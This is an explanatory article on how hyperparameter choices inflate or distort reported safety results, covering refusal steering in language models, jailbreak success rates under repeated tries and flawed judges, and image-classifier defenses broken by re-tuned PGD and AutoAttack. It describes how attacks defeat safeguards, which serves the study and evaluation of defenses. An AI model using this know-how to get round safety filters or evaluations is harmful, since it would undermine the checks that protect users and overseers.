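# Hyperparameter sensitivity in AI safety interventions

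## Settings in safety methods and how they are chosen

Methods for making AI systems safer have settings, called hyperparameters, that someone must choose. Examples are how strongly to alter a model's internal state and how suspicious an input must look before a filter blocks it. Developers mostly try several values and keep the one that worked best, and the safety they report can depend heavily on that choice. The result may not hold under a different value, a stronger attack or a new set of prompts.

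Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed direction to its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute from text, while the model runs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. They found a direction w associated with refusal and replaced the activations x at one layer with x + αw, where the coefficient α is the steering strength. Refusals of harmful requests peaked at an α of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell to nearly zero at larger values. He and colleagues suggest that steering this strongly disrupts the model's ability to reason. Their test counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it counts replies from a model too disrupted to produce such a phrase as non-refusals.

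Steering within the good range also increased needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting them, steering raised the larger model's refusals of unsafe requests from 68.5% to 95%, and its refusals of safe ones from 3% to 52%. To find the range, He and colleagues tried a series of strengths on three collections of prompts and picked the best range from the results, then reported their main results on the same three collections. They used a stricter procedure to choose the layer, scoring the candidates on separate prompts.

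### The terms

A *setting* is a value that people or a search procedure choose, rather than one the model learns from training data. A *safety intervention* is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to reduce or detect harmful behavior. Examples include steering, input filters, and extra training that removes dangerous knowledge.

*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu et al., 2021) describes machine learning as two nested loops. An algorithm trains the model in the inner loop, and someone searches in the outer loop for the settings that give the best training result. Steering doesn't require training the model, but it still involves an outer-loop search for settings.

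The line between a setting and a fixed part of the design is blurry. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, give the example of Adam, a popular optimizer (an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training). Its inventors included a small number, ε, in the formula to prevent division by zero, but other researchers later began to tune it. Steering also involves many choices that are easy to overlook. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, list fourteen settings, including the number of example pairs used to find the steering direction and the position in the text where steering is applied. They held most of these fixed, as nearly everyone does, and say that other values might have changed their findings.

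A *sweep* tries many combinations of settings and records the result of each. The *tuning budget* is the number of combinations allowed for a method, or for an attack on it. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tests every second layer in the middle part of the model and, where a method has a coefficient, every whole-number value from −3 to 3. In a model with 32 layers, this gives about sixty combinations. The search discards combinations that shift the model's predictions on harmless prompts too far and keeps the best of the rest.

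*Validation data* are used to choose the best settings, and *test data* are used to report the result. The two have to be separate, or the reported score partly measures how well the settings fit those particular prompts.

Tuning on separate data does not settle what the search should maximize. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a rule for finding the highest steering strength that does not make the model repeat itself. The search starts at 15 and goes down by one until the repetition stops, and the result is averaged over the validation samples. For models that refuse too much, the rule in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) picks the strength with the widest gap between compliance with requests that only look harmful and compliance with requests that are actually harmful. The two rules need not give the same strength.

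### Defense, attack and measurement

The layer, strength, threshold and learning rate of a safety intervention are settings of the defense. A reported safety figure also depends on two other groups of settings, which papers tend to cover less.

One group of settings belongs to the attack used to test a defense. The GCG attack, for example, searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. With its default settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times per prompt, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). Another attack, PAIR, has a second language model rewrite the request and needs at most 60 replies from its target. Most papers show an attack at a single *operating point*, or choice of settings, so readers cannot see how it would have performed with half or ten times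 the effort.

The other group of settings is part of the measurement: the template around the user's message, the way the software samples a reply, and the judge that decides whether the reply was harmful. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and changed only details that a careful researcher might have set either way, such as the numerical precision and the version of the template. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior, ranged from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system message.

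The judge is usually another language model, and its errors can look like differences in safety. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that a reply's style alone could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge misses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate the expected measured rate as T·s + F·(1 − s), where s is the true success rate, T is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and F is the share of harmless replies that it flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, a difference due entirely to the judge making different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

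Automatic judges do worst on the kind of replies that safety research most needs them to classify. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which one automatic judge had already marked as harmful. The human labelers agreed with that judge on 1,437. On a balanced selection of these replies, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample is hard because it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But an attack that generates thousands of candidate replies and keeps the ones the judge marks as harmful will produce the same kind of sample.

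### A minimum of a maximum

Write S(d, a) for the true attack success rate when the defense runs with settings d and the attack with settings a. The developer picks d. The attacker then looks at the result and picks the a that works best against it. So the claim that a method holds attacks to 5% is a claim about this quantity:

min over d of [ max over a of S(d, a) ]

Evaluators cannot try every attack setting, so the highest success rate they find can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. An under-tuned attack therefore makes a defense look better than it is. This is why evaluators ask for *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or tuned for the particular defense being tested.

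The minimum is biased because a developer can only estimate S from a limited number of prompts, and each estimate contains random error. The lowest of many estimates tends to be one where that error favors the defense. An over-searched defense also looks better than it is, so the two errors add up.

The choice of settings can also make a defense look weaker than it is. A developer may leave a good defense badly tuned, and an attacker who tries forty attack settings on a hundred prompts will overrate the best-scoring one. But an attacker who gets dangerous instructions from a model through one lucky attempt still has those instructions, whereas a lucky score on a hundred prompts does not make a defense more effective on the next hundred.

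The minimum in the formula should also be taken only over settings that leave the model usable, because a model that writes only nonsense has an attack success rate of zero. For example, V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), amplifies the instructions that should take priority over others in the prompt. At very high strengths, attempts to hijack the model failed because its text had degenerated. Judged by attack success rate alone, these settings would have looked secure.

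### Forty settings and some luck

Over-searching can make a setting look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries forty settings of a defense, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, and scores each on 100 prompts. Each score has an expected value of 10% and a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If the forty scores are independent, the lowest has an expected value of about 4%, and in nine out of ten such sweeps at least one setting scores 5% or lower. Choosing that setting appears to cut the attack success rate by at least half, although its true rate is still 10%.

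A test of the winning setting on fresh prompts would on average give 10% again. The size of the illusion depends on how many settings compete and how many prompts score them:

| Settings tried | Prompts per setting | True rate | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 10% | about 7% |
| 40 | 100 | 10% | about 4% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 10% | about 8% |

This effect is smaller in real sweeps because developers score every setting on the same prompts. Some prompts make the model fail under almost any setting and others under almost none, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and chance separates them less. If the correlation between scores is 0.5, the expected lowest value in the forty-setting example is between 5% and 6%. If the correlation is 1, the effect disappears. Settings also usually differ in their true performance, in which case the best setting's lead is partly real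 and partly due to chance, and developers can't tell from the sweep alone how much is due to each.

A hundred prompts is a realistic number for a safety evaluation. Beyer and colleagues report that common safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and they cite published evaluations on as few as 40. They calculate that 75 successful attacks out of 150 give a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%, which doesn't account for any selection among settings. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses rare failures, where the problem is worse. A defense that blocks every attack in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

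### Five tries instead of one

An attack's measured success rate depends on the attacker's budget, here the number of tries the evaluator allows. Suppose an attack on a model works in 30% of runs, and the runs are independent. With five tries, it fails every time with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its success rate rises from 30% to about 83% if one success is enough.

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this formula to a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG on the same model. GCG was given one reply per prompt, while the new attack was given 392 (eight samples under each of 49 sampling configurations) and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful. With 392 tries, a prompt that works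 only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison may still have ranked the attacks correctly, but that can't be determined from these numbers.

They also tried the simplest attack, sending the harmful request repeatedly without changing it. With 50 samples per prompt at a high sampling temperature (a setting that makes replies more random), 83% of the requests to Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded at least once. The best of seventeen elaborate attacks in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between the figures means little, but their closeness suggests that some of the success of elaborate attacks comes from the number of tries.

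When 30% is an average over prompts, the formula's 83% is the most that five tries can yield. That figure assumes the attack has the same chance of working on every prompt. If it instead always works on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest, five tries still give 30%. Real prompts lie somewhere between these two cases. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will, over 100 independent tries, report a success for 63% of the prompts even if the model never complies.

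Together, the two examples show how a reported score can fall far below an attacker's success rate without anyone lying or making an arithmetic mistake. The developer's sweep gave a score of 4% for a defense whose true rate was 10% per try. An attacker who tries each prompt five times, with the same 10% chance every time, gets through on 41% of them.

### Two honest searches, opposite conclusions

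Comparing two methods adds another problem. A search over one range of settings can support the conclusion that method J beats method K, while an equally honest search over another range supports the opposite. Cooper and colleagues call this *hyperparameter deception*.

Cooper and colleagues give an example from image classification. Wilson and colleagues had trained a network with several optimizers and found that plain ones such as SGD (stochastic gradient descent) did better than Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight. Cooper and colleagues reproduced this result when they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. When they repeated the search and tuned Adam's ε as well, all the optimizers performed about equally. The second search contradicts the original conclusion that SGD is better, though it does not show that Adam is better.

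In a follow-up search, Cooper and colleagues settled on a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for ε, far above the customary default of 10⁻⁸. Most people would not look for useful values there, because a researcher who regards ε as a guard against division by zero has no reason to make it so large.

Significance tests do not catch this. In the first search, the confidence intervals supported SGD's lead, and they were correct for that search. Such intervals describe only how much the result varies when someone repeats the training with the same search. They do not cover searches that nobody ran, and there is no natural way to assign those searches probabilities, because researchers do not choose their search ranges at random.

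Cooper and colleagues therefore turn to modal logic, the logic of what is possible. They imagine a demon that wants to mislead the researcher and can run any searches it likes within a time budget t. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe from deception if there is no statement p such that the demon could lead the researcher to conclude p within time t and could also lead the researcher to conclude not-p within time t. The demon represents the worst case of choices that people ordinarily make by habit or accident. A sufficiently skeptical researcher can always meet the condition, but will quite often conclude nothing.

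The same thing could easily happen with a safety method such as He and colleagues' refusal steering. A team that swept strengths from 0.3 to 0.5 would report that steering makes the model refuse more harmful requests, while a team that swept only much larger strengths would report that it destroys refusal. Either team could then compare steering with another defense in good faith and get a ranking determined by the range it swept.

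The outcome of a comparison can depend on how much searching is done as well as where. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of Adam, one with only the learning rate tuned and one with all four settings tuned. On the classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate did better on average up to a budget of about 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all four settings overtook it on three of those tasks. Two papers with budgets of 10 and 60 trials could therefore correctly report different winners on the same task.

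Teja S and colleagues explain this by how error varies with a setting's value. If one method's error curve has a deep but very narrow valley and the other's has a shallower, wide one, a few random tries will probably hit the wide valley and miss the narrow one. The second method then does better when the tuning budget is small, and the first when it is large. The usual comparison, at the best known settings, shows only the depth of the valleys. The width may matter more to someone who has to deploy a defense on a new model and has time for only a handful of trials.

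### Three different failures

People call a safety result "fragile" or "sensitive to hyperparameters" when it has any of three problems, each of which needs a different response.

Selection inflates a method's reported score when the developer tries many settings and keeps only the best result, which is partly luck. In the example of the forty identical settings, the differences between scores are entirely luck. A fresh test with the chosen settings exposes the inflation by giving a worse score, even if the model and the attack haven't changed.

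He and colleagues ran this risk when they chose the steering strength on the same prompts they later reported results for, but it cannot explain much of their gain. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so a rate near 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and steering raised that rate by more than 26 points. Picking a range of strengths on the test prompts may have added a point or two.

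Some methods, including refusal steering, do work, but only within a narrow range of settings. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports an even narrower range with a steering direction for the effects of coffee on health, which worked well at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the model's output at 8. Other coffee-related directions in the same model had no visible effect below 10. Testing on new prompts of the same kind would not reveal a narrow range, because a developer who has found the right value will get the good result again, while the next person to use the method still has to find that value.

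One measure of how narrow the range of working settings is is the share of reasonable settings that beat a simple alternative. Deshpande and colleagues steered models into misbehaving to collect examples for training detectors of bad output. Their best configurations beat ordinary prompting as a source of such examples for three of the four kinds of misbehavior. Of the 136 configurations they tried, 41 beat prompting.

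*The working range moves.* A setting can have a good value under both the old and new conditions, but the value differs between them. Part of the same study shows this for the choice of layer to steer. Deshpande and colleagues steered a model at a single layer so that it wrote answers unfaithful to their source text, and trained a detector on the results. The numbers below are the detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random bad answer above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and training on examples from ordinary prompting gave 0.620.

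| Layer | Strength 9 | Strength 15 | Strength 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.692 | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| 17 | 0.614 | 0.676 | 0.656 |
| 25 | 0.589 | 0.653 | 0.663 |

The best steering strength is 9 at layer 6, 15 at layer 17 and 19 at layer 25. Using a strength of 9 at layer 25, or 19 at layer 6, would make steering look worse than prompting. The peaks are in test scores, so selection probably explains part of each one, but the whole pattern of scores shifts with depth, not just the peaks.

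New data can shift the range of settings that work, just as a new layer can. *ALTSTEER* (2026) examines methods that steer only when an internal signal marks a request as harmful. For one of them, a grid search on Llama-3.1 had picked layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. On datasets not used to build the signals, the existing methods no longer separated harmful from harmless requests reliably. The remedy is *re-tuning*, which means choosing the settings again under the new conditions. It helps only if someone notices the change and has labeled data to tune on.

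Some methods show none of these problems in their developers' sweeps. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) reports a steering method that scored higher on overall safety than the unsteered model at every layer tested. Its average score stayed between 94.05% and 94.81% whether the steering directions came from 10 examples, 200, or a number in between. V-Steer's average score also varied little over much of a grid of 24 combinations of strengths. However, that average covered several kinds of task and included hijacking attempts that failed only because the text had become incoherent.

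## Image-classifier defenses that failed when attacks were re-tuned

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers broke a series of published defenses for image classifiers, often by running a well-known attack for longer or with a different step size. The classifiers are small by current standards, and the attacks alter pixels, whereas attacks on language models alter prompts. But attackers and defenders largely shared code, test images and a definition of success, so their results show how much a single attack setting mattered.

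An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which allows changes of up to 8 levels on a scale of 255 that people hardly notice. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

### Projected gradient descent

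The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and repeats one update:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

L is a loss that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the true label y. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step size, α. Proj then pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from the original.

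Besides the step size α, the attacker chooses the number of steps and the number of restarts from new random starting points. If the steps are small, the attack may run out of them before it finds an input that changes the label, and if they are large, it can step past such an input. Restarts help when the attack gets stuck. As with the repeated tries in the previous section, only one has to succeed, but judge errors don't accumulate here because the attacker can see immediately whether the label has changed.

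*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines, explains that an attack generally needs more steps when ε is larger or the step size is smaller. It recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, which would mean the original attack stopped too early.

Attacks differ in how much tuning they need. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compared a full search, with eight values of the main setting and five repetitions, against smaller ones. Trying only one value weakened PGD and the other attacks by about 4%, and trying it without repetitions weakened them by roughly 15% to 19%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, was more sensitive: a learning rate ten times too large or too small reduced its performance by almost half. These figures are averages over models that mostly gave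 the attacks a usable gradient, unlike the defenses that became well known in 2018.

Defenders also use PGD. In *adversarial training*, they attack the training images with it and train the network to label the attacked images correctly. This is the min-max problem from the previous section, with the network's weights in place of the defender's settings.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an addition to adversarial training. A network's logits are the scores it computes for each category before it turns them into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training asks only that a photograph and its attacked copy get the same label. Adversarial logit pairing also penalizes any difference between their logits, by minimizing

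J + λ · (1/m) · Σ L( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

Here J is the ordinary loss on a batch of m images, f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the logits of an image and its attacked copy, L is now the squared difference, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues reported that their defense reached 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 16/255 and an attacker who knows everything about the model. Their version of plain adversarial training reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defense reached 1.5%. Their defense also seemed insensitive to its own setting, λ, since any value between about 0.2 and 1 worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

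The original evaluation used eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result. On ImageNet, the attacks ran for at most 10 steps and changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 per step. Each value could lie anywhere from 16/255 below the original to 16/255 above it, a range of 32/255, but ten such steps cover at most 20/255. An attack that started at one end of the range therefore could not reach the other.

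Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the evaluation code that came with the defense and found that accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the released ImageNet model had a robust accuracy of 0.6%, and it gave 98.6% of the images the wrong label they had chosen.

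Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images. It rose fairly smoothly for an ordinary network, but logit pairing sometimes made it lower and bumpier, so PGD needed more steps to increase it. Given enough steps, the attack reduced the accuracy of both the defended and undefended networks to near 0% at ε = 16/255.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the 0.6% result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% figure also belongs to a different network design from the one Engstrom and colleagues attacked. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% is therefore not quite a before-and-after measurement. It shows that the released defense failed, but not how far the unreleased models' scores would have fallen.

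In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) closed much of this gap by running weak and strong attacks on the same models. They searched a grid of step sizes and numbers of steps, then added restarts. They also tested two variants of Kannan and colleagues' method that take less compute and don't train on attacked images. *Clean logit pairing* penalizes differences between the logits of random pairs of images, and *logit squeezing* penalizes large logits. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the models.

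| Data and defense | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

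On MNIST, the default attack takes 40 steps of size 2.55/255, and the re-tuned attack takes 200 steps of size 50/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the default is 10 steps of size 2/255, and the re-tuned attack takes 400 steps of size 4/255. For the last column, the re-tuned attack is also run with restarts, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on Tiny ImageNet.

The attack's settings change the ranking as well as the scores. Under default PGD, the released logit-pairing model is the best defense on Tiny ImageNet by six points. Under the strongest attack, it is nearly 13 points worse than adversarial training, even though it was first trained on the full ImageNet and labeled 72% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 41% for the adversarially trained model.

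Restarts caused most of the drop in measured robustness for the low-compute defenses on MNIST. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss that PGD reached from 10,000 starting points for single images. For some images, only a few starts reached a high loss, so a single run would nearly always have missed them.

Adversarial logit pairing still did slightly better than adversarial training on MNIST, where it kept 88.9% accuracy under attack, and it led by about three points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but far less than its inventors had claimed. They could not rule out that even this gain came from a loss surface that made attacks hard to optimize.

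### Obfuscated gradients

The bumpy loss surface was a mild case of obfuscated gradients, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had described earlier that year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defense obfuscates gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not eliminate adversarial examples. They examined nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, whose developers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defense's own paper had set.

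The update formula shows why a default attack stalls. If a defense rounds pixel values to a few coarse levels before the network reads them, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the network's input unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so xᵢ₊₁ equals xᵢ and running more steps doesn't help. Other defenses add randomness, so that each gradient describes only one random draw, or pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

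*Thermometer encoding*, one of the nine, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defense's inventors knew that PGD could not handle this, so they built a special attack, under which their CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 50%. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by running the network forward with the real encoding but computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of it.

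The inventors had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without any encoding. The inventors had trained the network against their own weak attack, and it had learned to resist little else. A badly tuned attack can therefore inflate the reported score and also weaken a defense trained with it.

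Some of the other failures look more like ordinary under-tuning of the original attacks. *Stochastic activation pruning*, which switches off random parts of the network, was first tested with a single-step attack. An attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0%. Another defense randomly resizes and pads the image. Its inventors measured 32.8% accuracy under an attack over a small fixed set of random patterns, and dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%.

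The nine defenses involve two kinds of error. More steps and more random draws were enough to defeat pruning and resizing, but thermometer encoding required a different attack method, because no amount of computation would have helped an attacker who followed its zero gradient.

Ordinary test results can suggest that an attack is too weak, even before anyone tries a new one. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs: one big step works better than many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a larger ε does not make the attack more successful. An attack with unlimited ε should always succeed, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken. Another sign is that an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access. This happened in the thermometer paper, where images made to fool a different network cut the combined defense's accuracy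 to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack left it at 80%.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive attacks

Researchers soon began testing their defenses with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defense papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them.

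Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that each illustrated a different idea, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they chose the defenses before they knew the results and left none out afterwards. They also sent their findings to the defenses' inventors, and all but one group replied, agreeing that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many of the inventors had tested their defense with an attack that someone else had adapted to a different one, without rethinking it. Others had maximized a loss that could reach its maximum without changing the label. Some had used too few steps or repetitions. As with thermometer encoding, several had combined their idea with adversarial training against a weak attack, and the result was less robust than adversarial training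 alone.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to carefully tune the attack to each new defense. If they are right, following a checklist or spending a fixed tuning budget on the attack is not enough to make a defense paper trustworthy. The defense has to be tested by someone who understands it and wants it to fail, which is a difficult role for its inventors.

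### An attack without free settings

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) took nearly the opposite approach in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They argued that even careful researchers were getting evaluations wrong because every new defense needed new attack settings. Their tool, AutoAttack, doesn't require the user to choose any settings.

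The attack replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks by rule. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The large early steps explore the allowed range, and the smaller later ones refine what they found.

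The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also fail when a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A developer can cause this without meaning to, since multiplying all logits by a large constant changes no label but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, which divides the gap between the top logits by another gap between logits, so that any such constant cancels out. AutoAttack runs its improved PGD with each loss, plus two existing attacks, one of which, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

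Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, with the same settings throughout, to re-test 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts, a test that takes far more computation.

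Most of these gains came from the new loss rather than the automatic step size. Averaged over 43 of the models, accuracy with cross-entropy was 54.8% against the best ordinary PGD version tested and 54.0% against the version with automatic steps. Switching the latter to the new loss lowered accuracy to 48.5%. The effect was much larger for some individual models. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy against cross-entropy but 0% against the new loss. An evaluator who carefully swept step sizes, numbers of steps and restarts, but kept using cross-entropy, could have missed this weakness.

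*k-Winners-take-all*, one of the thirteen defenses, shows why it helps to combine different attacks. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image therefore switch different values on and off, which makes the gradient useless, as its inventors intended. AutoAttack, which was not adapted to this defense, lowered its robust accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.4%, while one of the gradient-based attacks did not change a single label.

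This is limited evidence against the claim that attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and a hand-made attack may still find a lower robust accuracy. They also had to adjust it for nine models with random components by averaging 20 gradients per step, changing Square Attack's rule for accepting an update and leaving out another attack. The adjusted version found lower accuracies than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven of them, but a person had to notice that the defenses were random and know how to adapt the attack. Automation works well for defenses that resemble those the tool's designers had in mind, but Tramèr and colleagues are right that attacks on other defenses cannot be automated.

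AutoAttack became the standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used it to build a public ranking that grew to more than 120 models, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as still the most widely used benchmark in the field. A common test removes the temptation to pick a convenient attack setting, but it also gives every developer the same fixed target to tune against, which adaptive attacks are supposed to prevent.

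Later work also tried to automate the human's part in these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code for image defenses and asked them to break the defenses. Their agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. With a stronger model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research defenses. These figures are for the models available in March 2025.

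### Early stopping and weight decay

Two studies in 2020 found that the defenders' own settings explained much of the apparent progress among the defenses that held up.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained image classifiers can become less robust if they are trained too long. Longer training usually improves an ordinary classifier's accuracy on new images, or at least doesn't reduce it. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even as the network kept improving on its training images. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting* and found it on four image datasets and with several training methods.

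Choosing the number of training rounds well improved robustness as much as several years of new algorithms had. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training, a method from 2017, reached 57.7% accuracy under attack if they stopped it at the right moment. TRADES, then one of the leading methods, had reported 56.6% with the same network design and the same attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

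These comparisons are flawed because Rice and colleagues picked the stopping point by looking at the test images, a practice they say the published TRADES result also relied on. This is the selection problem from the previous section, with saved versions of the network in place of steering strengths. To check how much it mattered, they set aside 1,000 training images, chose the stopping point on those, and only then used the test set. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images.

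A loss of 0.2 points is small compared with the 8 points that early stopping gained in the CIFAR-10 run, so choosing on test data was bad practice but did not produce the gain. Luck could raise the chosen score very little, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which puts the standard error of each score at about half a point, and neighboring versions of a network make mostly the same mistakes.

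The comparison with TRADES is also weakened by a difference in weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported finding the difference when they read the code. Rice and colleagues had set weight decay to 0.0005 and the TRADES group had set it to 0.0002, but neither had presented this as part of its method.

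Pang and colleagues listed the settings used in 21 implementations of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found three different weight decays, batch sizes from 32 to 256 images, and training lengths from 30 to 300 rounds. They then varied the settings one at a time. For plain adversarial training of a large network, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 49.5% to 56.6%. Accuracy on unattacked images only rose from 85.9% to 86.1%, so a developer who measured only that would have had little reason to prefer either value.

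Their results make it possible to separate the algorithm from the setting. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack, for the same network design and ε = 8/255:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

TRADES beats plain adversarial training by about two points at either weight decay, while raising the weight decay adds about three. TRADES therefore looks worse than plain training if it is run at its original weight decay and plain training at the higher one. With the settings swapped, it looks five points better. Rice and colleagues were right that new algorithms had received too much credit, but part of their evidence came from a better weight decay.

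Pang and colleagues report that the higher weight decay improved TRADES by about 4 points, enough to beat the best published result at the time. The matching rows in their results show gains of 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on network size and other settings. They warn that their findings may not hold for other data.

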